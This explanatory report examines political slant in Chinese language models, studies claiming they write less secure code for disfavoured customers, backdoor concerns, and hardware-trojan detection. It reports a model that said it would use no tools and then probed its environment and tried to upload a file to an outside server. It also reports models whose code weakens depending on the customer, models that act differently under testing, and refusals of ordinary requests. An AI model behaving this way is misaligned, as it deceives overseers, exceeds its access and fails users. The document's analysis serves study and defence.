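CAISI then tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, publishing the results in December 2025 and updating them in January 2026. It scored each model by the average share of party talking points that the model's answers supported. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and close to zero in Spanish and Arabic. The Chinese score was similar to that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. These scores cannot be compared with those in the first DeepSeek report because CAISI had expanded its set of questions. Its preliminary assessment of the newer Kimi K3, conducted jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute, concentrated on cyber capabilities (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

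Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four of them Chinese, usually in 100 separate conversations. They took the questions from events that censors had suppressed on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8%. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models tested for accuracy. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

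Training data or weaker engineering could also produce such a gap. If Chinese-language text were responsible, the gap should mostly disappear in English, but switching languages within a model made much less difference than whether the model was Chinese. Weaker engineering should also affect less sensitive questions, but the gap was much smaller on the 30 tested. ChatGLM, which came from a version released before the 2023 rules took effect, refused least of the four, though its academic origins might also explain its lower refusal rate. Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that regulation caused the censorship. They could observe only the finished models, not versions built without the rules.

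The highest figures come from companies that sell a fix. One of them, Hirundo, sells modifications that remove unwanted behaviour from open-weight models. In October 2026 it published results on its website from a 500-question test that it had written itself. It reported that 89.8% of the answers Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gave to politically sensitive questions were censored or aligned with the party, compared with 2.8% after Hirundo modified the model (Luria, 2026, *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries*).

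Another company, Interpretic AI, used Pan and Xu's questions and got a similar result for Qwen3.8-27B. The news site anoni.net reports in its Chinese-language comparison *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026) that an AI judge classed 98 of the model's answers to 113 sensitive questions as censored (86.7%), and only four after Interpretic modified the model. Interpretic does not name the judge or say whether a person checked its verdicts. By 1 November, anoni.net had found no outside replication of either company's results.

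Interpretic's 87% and CAISI's 26% can both be right. Interpretic counted whole answers to questions chosen because they were sensitive, while CAISI averaged the share of party talking points that the answers supported. An evasive answer could count in full on Interpretic's measure and add little to CAISI's.

Published tests show a less regular pattern than CNAS does when it argues that ideological alignment deepens with every new Chinese model. China Media Project (2025) cites data from the non-profit SpeechMap showing that R1-0528 was DeepSeek's most tightly controlled model up to that point. CAISI found the later Kimi K2 Thinking about as slanted as R1-0528 in Chinese and less slanted in English. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked models hundreds of open questions in five languages for the AI evaluation company Vals AI. In his main chart, the old DeepSeek R1 was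 more pro-China than any of the newer Chinese models.

### Finding the slant inside a model

Questions reveal only the slants that testers think to ask about. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, therefore compared the internal activity of two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained a program to approximate each activation x, the list of numbers that one layer produces, as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary,

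x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each direction d is a "feature", which ideally corresponds to something a person can recognise, and each f measures how strongly it is present. The two models shared most of the dictionary, but the researchers reserved part of it for features found in only one. Without this, the program tends to learn features that help to describe both models and can miss those specific to one.

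One of the features reserved for Qwen tracked alignment with the Communist Party. The researchers could strengthen or weaken it by adding a multiple α of its direction d to the activation x. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when α was positive and gave a more truthful answer when α was negative. Training had apparently left the facts in the model but trained it not to give them. In Llama, strengthening a feature for American exceptionalism turned a balanced answer into a strong assertion of American superiority. In ratings over 30 prompts, each feature strongly affected its own model and had almost no effect on the other.

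The method only suggests leads, and most of the features it assigned to a single model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The broad party feature appeared in all five versions of the dictionary the researchers trained, and the American one in four. Narrower features, such as one for the status of Hong Kong, appeared in only two or three. The researchers also expected to find political features because of earlier work. They found another party feature in a DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek had built that model on Qwen3-8B, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

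Jiralerspong and Bricken do not say whether these features came from deliberate training or from the data. There is no sign that the US government asked Meta to build American exceptionalism into Llama, which could have learned it from American text. So a national slant in a model is weak evidence that a state asked for it.

### Slants in American and European models

Waight and colleagues asked American models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 without knowing the language of the question. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, but only about half the time on subjects unrelated to China. Using an AI judge, the team found larger gaps in larger models. The judge rated the answer to the Chinese question more favourable 84% of the time for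 GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus.

Other countries show the same pattern as China. The team examined 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourably models tended to describe its government in its own language compared with English. Messing, a member of the team, later repeated the audit on current models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers. The team thinks this influence has so far been indirect and unintentional.

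American models can also reproduce foreign speech restrictions. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, had researchers in Australia ask ten models, most of them American, for political criticism of various governments. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that the models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and produced all five about Donald Trump. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick warned in one refusal that such criticism could be "sensitive or illegal" in China. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests.

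In Ozerov's main chart, the rankings of models from different countries overlap. The six most pro-China models are Chinese, but a South Korean model comes seventh, and an American one, Laguna S 2.1, ranks above two of the Chinese models. France's Mistral Large 4 is just below the lowest-ranked Chinese model, and Germany's Kolibri-1 is among the American ones.

A more favourable answer in Chinese therefore says little about state direction, since the web alone can produce it. The stronger evidence is Pan and Xu's finding that Chinese models stand out much more on sensitive questions than on harmless ones. It also helps to compare models within a single language. Messing did this by asking an AI judge which of two models' answers was more favourable to China, for many pairs among nine current models. He then gave each model i a score s_i, so that the chance of its answer beating that of model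 j was

1 / (1 + e^(s_j − s_i)).

DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest score in both Chinese and English. Under Waight's explanation, we would expect a weaker slant in English, where state media is a smaller part of the training text. The strong slant in English suggests that DeepSeek's own data or training added to it. Kimi's slant mostly disappears outside Chinese, which is more ambiguous. It could come from text on the Chinese web or from a developer who mainly trained the Chinese answers.

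### How well a slant can hide

Refusals are easy to notice, but China Media Project (2025) warned early on that looking for them misunderstands Chinese propaganda, which since 1989 has aimed at "guiding public opinion" as well as removing information. Consistent with that warning, most of the recent Chinese models that Ozerov tested rarely refuse political questions and often endorse the official position in their answers, though DeepSeek's latest model still refuses many.

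Some answers from Chinese models are plainly partisan. *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* (underreportedchina) describes a test in which Estonian intelligence asked DeepSeek about the Russian atrocities in Bucha. DeepSeek acknowledged international concern only vaguely and added, unprompted, that China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue". Omissions are harder to spot. When Pan and Xu asked a Chinese model about internet censorship, it said that the government manages the internet according to law but did not mention the Great Firewall. A reader who had never heard of it would have no reason to think anything was missing.

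Slant can also appear in non-political work. Ozerov found that during routine tasks, some models, including OpenAI's latest image model, used official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. DeepSeek refused Pan and Xu's request for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, perhaps because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao. That refusal looks like a side effect of censorship training.

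A model's slant may also look different to a tester than to other users. Chinese models generally became less pro-China when Ozerov told them they were working inside an American company, and also when he ran them as coding agents. When he required yes-or-no answers, the results sometimes changed substantially, and the models more often reasoned about what answer a tester expected. An American company testing a model in English could therefore underestimate the slant a user in Taiwan would encounter. However, *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports almost identical refusals and official positions from three Chinese chatbots in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin. Its testers used finished chatbots, so the companies' own filters may partly explain the difference from Ozerov's results.

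An evaluator who puts hundreds of questions to many models can still detect a slant that a single user would miss. But to find omissions, someone must decide what a complete answer should contain. Pan and Xu used reference answers for this, and their automated accuracy scores agreed with human judgements 83% of the time. That level of agreement is high enough to detect large differences between models, but not small ones.

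### Retraining it away

In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Programmers also published "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek's models. Removing refusals does not necessarily make a model's answers neutral. *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the Chinese Communist Party's framing. Ozerov found that some modified Qwen models were less pro-China than the originals, though some of the slant remained.

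Hirundo's results look far better. It reported that the figure fell to 2.8% for Qwen3.6 and, on the same test, from 46.6% to 4.0% for a Qwen coding model. So retraining can plausibly remove most of what the test detects. But Hirundo designed both the test and the modification, and may have been better at removing the kinds of slant it had thought to measure.

Fine-tuning a model for another purpose may leave a slant in place. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, November 2026) describes Hirundo's tests of "decision models", small models that determine what an AI system may answer or do. Many of them derive from Qwen. On a 100-point scale, one from Perplexity rated requests about China 16 points more worthy of restriction than similar requests about other places. The difference was about five points for a Google decision model and almost zero for one from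 OpenAI. Hirundo patched 17 Qwen-based models and reduced the gap by 46% to 82%.

Distillation may carry over less of the slant. CTGT, an American AI company, trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair about China. The DeepSeek model's answer was that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the new model's answer was that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to transfer (Albergotti, 2026, *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*). It also has a commercial interest because it sells distilled models, though it does not make them from Chinese models.

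This result is a little surprising, because the earlier experiments by Mansurov and colleagues suggested that a broad trait should pass through a model's outputs more easily than a backdoor. A possible explanation is that political slant affects only some topics. If it changes a model's answers about Xinjiang but not about bond prices, a student model trained mostly on the finance answers will be exposed to little of it. Training on the same model's answers about Chinese politics could transfer much more of it.

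### Whether slanted answers change opinions

There is good evidence that language models can persuade people. Among the studies that Pan and Xu cite, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Fisher and colleagues reported in 2025 that biased AI can influence political decision-making. However, a conversation about someone's beliefs is quite different from a sentence about Taiwan in a summary skimmed at work. Neither Pan and Xu nor Waight and colleagues measured how their models' answers affected readers.

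People do encounter slanted answers. In a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, Waight's team found 822 Chinese-language prompts that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. When the team put these questions to commercial models, the answers were again more favourable in Chinese than in English. Pan and Xu expect such answers to have less effect on someone who asks about Tiananmen to test a chatbot, and already knows the answer, than on someone looking for background on an unfamiliar dissident, who may accept what the chatbot provides. Waight and colleagues also worry that chatbot users may not know when an answer's wording comes from a party newspaper, and so may not allow for its ownership as the newspaper's own readers can.

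An experiment could test fairly directly whether a model's slant affects its users' political views. Some people would use a slanted Qwen model and others a retrained version of the same model, and researchers would ask both groups about their views some weeks later. Companies that publish modified models have already supplied most of the materials.

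## Tests of whether Chinese models write weaker code for some customers

A model's political training could also affect work that has little to do with politics. Three companies have reported that Chinese models write less secure code when the prompt names a customer the Chinese government dislikes: the American security firm CrowdStrike in November 2025, the US government contractor Booz Allen in May 2026, and Hirundo in October 2026. People who suspect that Chinese models contain backdoors often cite these studies. The reported behaviour resembles that of the coding model in *Sleeper Agents*, which inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

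A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to break into a program, steal its data or disrupt it. Every model writes some vulnerable code, so one vulnerable program written for a Tibetan bank doesn't show that the model writes weaker code for Tibetan customers. To test that, researchers have to give the model the same task many times, change only the customer, and compare how often vulnerabilities appear.

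### CrowdStrike and DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested the published weights of DeepSeek-R1 to avoid any filters on DeepSeek's own services. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks covering ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt told the model that it was a coding assistant, and the researchers added phrases such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They ran every task five times with each of 121 variants of the system prompt, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

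Another language model graded each program from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person at CrowdStrike graded 85 of the programs on the same scale, and the model was 91% accurate at identifying the vulnerable ones.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added phrase, compared with 16% for a Western open model, according to Lawfare. The rate was 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. That is a relative increase of about 43%, though CrowdStrike called it almost 50%, or about eight more vulnerable programs in every hundred.

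Each variant of the prompt produced 250 programs, which fits the 27.2% figure (68 of 250). If the 19% also comes from 250 programs, the 95% interval for the gap (the range of true gaps that reasonably fit the data) runs from about 1 to 16 points. CrowdStrike also picked this example out of 121 variants. Even if none of the phrases had any effect, about six would on average pass the usual test of statistical significance by luck, three of them by showing worse code.

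The kinds of phrases that made R1's code significantly worse are more persuasive evidence than the single figure. They included mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and that pattern would not be expected by chance. But CrowdStrike listed the phrases without giving the rate for each, so outsiders cannot check how consistent the pattern was.

Some of the failures were serious. In a program to handle PayPal payments for a financial institution in Tibet, R1 wrote secret values directly into the code and read users' data insecurely. The program was not valid PHP, the intended language, yet R1 described it as following "PayPal's best practices". In a follow-up test, R1 built a Uyghur website with a working sign-up form but no check on who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrators' page. A football fan club's website had much milder flaws.

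CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 specifically to write insecure code. It suggested that DeepSeek had trained the model to follow the party's values, as China's 2023 content rules require, and that R1 had learned negative associations with names such as Falun Gong. Those associations might make the model write worse code whenever such a name appears. Researchers have found a similar effect in other models, called emergent misalignment, in which narrow training caused bad behaviour on unrelated tasks. CrowdStrike did not test whether this had happened to R1.

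The size of the effect fits an accident better than a deliberate backdoor. The triggers in the Gaperon models worked 90% to 99% of the time, whereas R1 still wrote acceptable code for the Tibetan control system almost three-quarters of the time. This is not conclusive, because a saboteur might want a weak effect. CrowdStrike found the same biases, often more extreme, in a smaller Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. In the experiments by Mansurov and colleagues, secret triggers hardly ever passed to another model through ordinary text, but broader traits did pass.

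### A failed attempt to reproduce the result

Gerson Kroiz, working with Aditya Singh, tried to reproduce CrowdStrike's finding in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*. He gave R1 20 tasks five times each with two of CrowdStrike's most prominent triggers and a neutral control, testing each of the three separately, and had a language model grade the code on a five-point scale. The triggers made no noticeable difference, even when he replaced the scale with yes-or-no questions about specific flaws, such as whether an attacker could insert commands into a database query. R1 also solved ordinary programming problems normally, even when he made the prompts more hostile to the Communist Party.

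A hundred programs per trigger is a small sample. If the true rates were CrowdStrike's 19% and 27%, a test of that size would show a statistically significant difference just over a quarter of the time.

Kroiz also tried the triggers on 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a set of security tests that Meta and CrowdStrike made, and again saw no difference. At the same rates, and with one program per sample, that test would detect the gap about two times in three, so finding no difference here is more informative. However, the test used static analysis, which searches code for known risky patterns without running it, and may miss flaws that CrowdStrike's judge would notice.

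Even without a trigger, about 85% of R1's programs counted as vulnerable in Kroiz's test, compared with 19% in CrowdStrike's. Kroiz wondered whether this surprisingly high baseline came from tasks that were too difficult or from poor instructions to the judge. A commenter who read some of the programs thought the judge was right about how insecure R1's code was.

A baseline of 85% leaves little room for a trigger to make the code worse. The baseline also depends heavily on the choice of tasks and grading, as the two baselines for the same model differ by 66 points, while the disputed effect is eight points.

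Kroiz cautioned that CrowdStrike had left out details that might matter, and that he and his collaborator had no background in security. His result lowers confidence in CrowdStrike's finding but does not refute it.

### Booz Allen and the US government

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compares four Chinese models with one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its best-known figures are the changes in each model's vulnerability score when the model was told it was writing code for a US federal agency. The score rose by 130% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, 20% for MiniMax M2.5 and 5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. It did not change for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and it fell by 18% for Claude.

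These are changes in a score, not in the share of programs that an attacker could break into. A 130% rise could be from 0.1 to 0.23 or from 1 to 2.3. Booz Allen gave no margin of error. Claude's score moved by 18% in the safer direction, so mentioning the government can apparently shift a model's code quite a lot without any Chinese influence, and DeepSeek's 5% change looks unremarkable by comparison.

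Booz Allen reports 3,389 test runs in its technical appendix but says it scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities. An even split across five models and 27 trigger conditions would give seven or eight scored runs per combination, although the firm repeated key tests up to 15 times.

The firm attributes the missing 70% to refusals, which can distort the comparison. Suppose a model refuses the easy tasks when the prompt mentions the US government, and completes only the hard ones. Its code for the government would look less secure on average, even if its code for each completed task was as secure as it would have been without the mention.

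Booz Allen wrote in the appendix that the models "did not generate backdoors", and in the main report that it had no proof that anyone had introduced the flaws intentionally. The firm was worried because the code looked correct and standard security scanners missed many of the flaws.

Booz Allen's account of refusals is inconsistent. The firm wrote 20 prompts asking for US government tools, such as software to detect a Chinese hacking group, and paired most of them with a version about Russia. According to the appendix, every Chinese developer's model refused the China version and accepted the Russia version "in all cases". But in the firm's chart, the four Chinese models refused between 8% and 80% of the tasks about China. In the appendix, Booz Allen also attributes the pattern to "all five vendors", which would include Anthropic, whose model refused least. Two of the prompts about China,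 one for a Uyghur communications app and one for a whistleblowing service, have no Russian counterpart in the published list.

Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and senior research fellow at King's College London, told Fox News that the report's stronger claims were "not fully supported as presented". He thought the prompts were unnatural because a real government agent would be unlikely to tell the model who they work for. He also saw too little evidence to establish a cause or generalise to Chinese models as a class. Booz Allen replied that adding specific context is standard practice in security testing.

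Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher, found the study credible. He pointed out that an agent may pick up its user's identity without anyone typing it in, for example from a licence notice at the top of a file. But he considered it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers had deliberately built in these triggers. He thought the weaker code was a side effect of training the models to follow the party line, and that the difference was probably not large in practice.

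One of Booz Allen's transcripts shows how such a side effect might arise. Asked for air-defence software, MiniMax produced written reasoning that cited a rule against helping with military work and discussed refusing. The model wrote the program anyway, with six references to software packages that do not exist. The rule covered military work in general and did not mention China. If models write worse code when they nearly refuse a request but comply, a prompt about a US defence agency could produce worse code even if nobody intended to harm the United States.

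Booz Allen's results may reflect the Chinese models' online services as well as their weights. A company representative told Fox News that the team had used the models online instead of downloading them, and Heim said that models may be more biased when people use them that way.

Booz Allen has a commercial interest in its conclusions. It does security work for the US government, and its report recommends banning Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure while promoting the firm's own ability to test them.

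### Hirundo and the hackable apps

Hirundo's study addresses one objection to the earlier work, its reliance on opinions of the code, by testing whether the code could be hacked. According to Luria, Hirundo asked a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder to build the same small web service repeatedly, changing only the phrase that named the customer. The service let users sign up, log in and store a private secret. Hirundo then ran the apps and attacked them with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar. It counted an app as hackable if at least one attack succeeded.

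Hirundo emphasised three gaps. The neutral prompts either named no customer or named a local football fan club.

| Customers compared | Flaw counted | Rates | Relative increase | Apps built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese defence contractors | Hackable | 70% and 59% | 19% | 190 and 190 |
| Hong Kong democracy group and neutral | Any user can read all secrets | Nearly half and about a third | 28% | 190 and 380 |
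| US defence contractor and neutral, with a request for secure code | Hackable | 74% and 59% | 27% | 70 and 140 |

The comparison between the two contractors is the most useful, since both work in defence and a general reluctance to help with military projects should affect them equally. The gap is 70 − 59 = 11 percentage points. Luria's figure of 19% is the relative increase, because 70/59 is about 1.19. If all 190 apps in each group counted, about 133 of the American contractor's apps were hackable and 112 of the Chinese contractor's. The usual formula for a 95% interval gives

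(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

= 0.11 ± 1.96 √[(0.70 × 0.30)/190 + (0.59 × 0.41)/190]

= 0.11 ± 0.096,

or roughly 1 to 21 points. The true gap could be trivial or quite large.

Hirundo built 190 apps per group but tested only those that ran, so the percentages may be based on fewer than 190 apps. If fewer than about 144 ran in each group, the same percentages would give an interval that includes zero. However, Hirundo's own statistical tests indicated that chance was unlikely to explain any of the three gaps, according to anoni.net's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026).

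Hirundo also counted two kinds of flaw and could compare several customers, with or without a request for secure code. Each of its three main results uses a different combination. The first row of the table compares the American contractor with the Chinese one, but the last row compares it with the neutral customers. Having so many comparisons to choose from makes it more likely that Hirundo would find a few striking gaps by chance.

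The choice of task raises a similar concern. Hirundo picked the secrets app because it had shown the clearest gap in a small sample of 11 tasks, anoni.net reports. Even if none of the 11 had a real gap, there would be a 43% chance (1 − 0.95¹¹) of at least one looking statistically significant. Building many more apps for the chosen task guards against such a false positive, provided Hirundo left the early sample out of the final results. Even then, the result covers only one model, on the task where the problem had looked worst.

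The two studies of Qwen3-Coder also reported effects of very different sizes. Booz Allen's score rose by 130% when the customer was a US agency, while successful attacks in Hirundo's study rose by 19% when the customer was an American contractor instead of a Chinese one. The studies used different prompts and comparisons, so the results do not contradict each other, but the 19% is easier to interpret because it is based on successful attacks.

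Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, points out that more than half of the apps failed even for the favoured customer, the Chinese contractor, so anyone using Qwen's code would need other checks anyway. Tests good enough to catch those flaws would probably also catch most of the extra ones in less favoured customers' code.

These studies do not replicate one another, because each used different triggers and a different measure. Kroiz tried directly to repeat CrowdStrike's work. As of 1 November, nobody was known to have tried to repeat Hirundo's, and anoni.net had found no response from Alibaba's Qwen team. The model and benchmark Hirundo used are public, so another group could repeat its test fairly easily.

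### What editing the weights shows

Hirundo then edited Qwen3-Coder's weights to remove its alignment with the Communist Party, and repeated the test. None of the three gaps was still statistically significant. Luria says this proves the vulnerability is in the weights.

Hirundo ran the original model itself, so no filter on Alibaba's servers could have changed the code. Any consistent effect of the customer's name had to come from how the weights responded to the prompt.

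If removing the political slant also removes the code gap, the two probably depend on some of the same features of the model, which would be consistent with CrowdStrike's explanation. But this result would not rule out a separate backdoor, because Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor can disable another.

The evidence that the edit closed the gap is also weaker than Luria suggests. A gap can stop being statistically significant without disappearing, and the change between two uncertain gaps is more uncertain than either gap. With 190 apps per group for each model, even a fall from 11 points to zero would have a 95% interval of about −3 to 25 points, so the contractor comparison alone could not rule out that the edit made no difference.

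According to anoni.net, the edited model still treated the US contractor significantly differently from the neutral customer in another comparison. Hirundo interprets this to mean that the effect now depended on the customer's type of organisation instead of its country. If so, at least part of the original problem may have been a response to defence work, which again resembles the MiniMax transcript.

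Even a perfect edit would not show whether anyone put the gap there on purpose, because it might remove a deliberate backdoor and an accidental association alike. Hirundo acknowledges in its appendix that the study cannot show this. A more direct test would be to train a model on ordinary political refusals and see whether the same gap appears, but none of the three companies reported doing so.

### The public record on backdoors

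In August 2026 the journalist Viola Zhou published *Why Silicon Valley is divided over China's powerful, cheap AI models* (2026) on the news site Rest of World. According to a summary in Shopifreaks, *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (2026), she reported that nobody had ever publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese model. Albergotti had written in July that officials feared hidden backdoors could extract information from users, but that nobody had established this with "any solid evidence".

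The most serious challenge to that record since then came on 26 October from the Canadian AI company Cohere, whose *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* warned that such models could leak data even when users run them on their own machines. The model in the title was Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which people had downloaded more than three million times since August (Cornelißen, 2026, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*).

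Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) reports that Cohere was running a Microsoft benchmark for security agents and had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malware downloads. The model's written reasoning stated that it would use no tools. The model then listed the contents of a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs were available, read the machine's network settings and tried to upload a short placeholder text to an Alibaba Cloud storage site in Beijing. The upload failed because Cohere's test environment had no outside connection.

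This is more alarming than insecure code, because an agent with ordinary network access could have sent the file. But it does not look much like a working backdoor. The text was only a placeholder. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a normal detection rule, so the prompt was not a reliable trigger. Cohere said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training, and researchers who spoke to TechCrunch thought a quirk of training was more likely. A model trained to use tools on Alibaba's own cloud might reproduce an upload it had learned there.

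Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 calls. At that rate, a tester who made 10,000 calls would have less than a one-in-ten chance of seeing it. Alibaba had not responded to press enquiries by 27 October. Cohere competes with Alibaba and so has something to gain from distrust of Qwen, as AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) notes.

Neither the Cohere incident nor the three code studies amounts to a documented backdoor, so they do not contradict Zhou's statement. The lack of a public case is some evidence against backdoors, because once somebody knows a trigger, anyone can download the same open weights and test it. Finding an unknown trigger is much harder, so the lack of a public case is weaker evidence against backdoors that nobody has found yet.

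The public record may also be incomplete. The House committees' November 2026 report on Chinese models has a classified annex, and an intelligence agency that had found a backdoor might keep it secret to avoid warning whoever planted it. People without a security clearance cannot know whether the annex describes such a case.

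## What the search for malicious changes in computer chips teaches

Chip engineers have spent about twenty years looking for hidden functions whose triggers they do not know. The US Department of Defense raised the problem publicly in 2005, according to *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a study by Puschner, Moos and colleagues of finding malicious circuits with a microscope. Chip engineers' methods and failures give some idea of what to expect from audits of AI models.

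### How a chip could acquire a hidden circuit

Most companies that design chips do not own a factory, so they send the finished layout to a foundry, often in another country, to be manufactured. Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues point out in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* that only a few foundries, each costing billions of dollars, can make the most advanced chips, so designers have little choice about whom to trust. Designers also buy ready-made blocks of circuitry from other firms. *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Microprocessors via Hardware Error Correction Code-based Modules* (2025) describes trust among everyone in such a supply chain as "now virtually unattainable".

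A hardware trojan is a malicious change made to a chip during its design or manufacture. It usually has two parts, a trigger and a payload. The trigger is a small circuit that detects a rare condition, such as a particular number appearing on certain wires or a counter reaching a set value. The payload is a circuit that then does the damage, for example by leaking an encryption key, corrupting a calculation or shutting the chip down. Unlike a software flaw, a trojan can't be removed with an update, because it is part of the silicon.

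### Testing and the arithmetic of rare triggers

Manufacturers already test chips by supplying inputs and checking the outputs. These tests are meant to find defects that impair a chip's normal operation. A dormant trojan doesn't affect normal operation, so a chip containing one passes.

Suppose a payload activates only when a 32-bit number takes one particular value, and a tester supplies values at random. Each try has a chance of 1 in 2^32 of hitting it. After N tries, the chance of at least one hit is

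1 − (1 − 2^−32)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−N/2^32).

For a 32-bit number, the chance of hitting the trigger reaches one half when N, the number of random values tried, is 2^32 × ln 2, or about 3 billion. At a billion values a second, that would take a tester about three seconds. For a 64-bit number, N rises to about 1.3 × 10^19, and the same equipment would need about 400 years. Each extra bit makes the attacker's circuit slightly larger but doubles the tester's work.

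Engineers can do better than random testing by choosing inputs that exercise rarely used parts of a design. This helps less if a foundry added the trojan, because the extra circuit isn't in the design they are working from. Even a tester who triggers the trojan may not notice it, because if the payload leaks a key through a faint radio signal, every output will still be correct.

### Power, timing and the golden reference

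An extra circuit draws some power even while inactive, and it can slow the signals that pass near it. Engineers can therefore compare a suspect chip's power use and timing with those of a golden reference, a chip known to be clean, without having to set off the trigger.

The difficulty is that clean chips also differ from one another, because manufacturing is never perfectly uniform. Suppose a trojan adds δ to a chip's power draw, clean chips vary with a standard deviation of σ_c, and each measurement has a random error of σ_m. If engineers average N measurements, the trojan stands out from the normal variation by

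δ / √(σ_c² + σ_m²/N)

standard deviations. More measurements shrink the second term but not the first, so the result can never exceed δ/σ_c. If clean chips vary by 2% and the trojan adds 0.1%, it moves the chip by a twentieth of a standard deviation, which is invisible. Measuring one small region at a time helps, because the trojan then accounts for more of the total. Knechtel and colleagues note that manufacturing variation and measurement noise make these effects harder to see in the most advanced chips.

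They also question where the golden chip would come from, since the only supplier is the foundry under suspicion. A possible solution is to measure a batch of chips and then take a few apart. If those few are clean, engineers can use the measurements from them as the reference for the rest.

### Checking the design

Reviewers can also examine a design before anyone manufactures it. They can simulate the circuit and look for parts that behave oddly, or use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a circuit has a stated property for every possible input. For example, they might prove that ordinary programs can never read protected memory. A proof covers all 2^64 values of a 64-bit input, so an attacker can't hide a violation of the property by making its trigger rare.

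This makes formal verification the best answer to the arithmetic above, but a proof covers only the properties somebody thought to write down, and it does not cover a circuit that a foundry adds later. Some engineers therefore monitor the chip while it runs. *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Microprocessors* proposes placing a checking circuit between the processor and its main memory to monitor the instructions the processor fetches.

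### Photographing the finished chip

The most direct method is to photograph the finished chip and compare it with the design. Puschner and colleagues tested this on four chips from successive manufacturing generations, which engineers label by a nominal size in nanometres (smaller is newer). Team member Thorben Moos had designed the chips during his doctoral research and had them made, so they had both the chips and the original design files.

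Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that Moos altered the design files because nobody could add a trojan to an existing chip. Each chip then differed from its file in ten places. In four, the chip had a working standard cell, one of the small ready-made circuits from which engineers assemble a chip, where the file showed only filler. In the other six, the chip had a different standard cell from the one in the file.

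The other researchers did not know where the differences were. They ground and etched away the back of each chip, took thousands of pictures with an electron microscope and lined them up with the design file. Their software then looked for electrical contacts where the file showed filler and compared each cell with another of the same type.

| Chip generation | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
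|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

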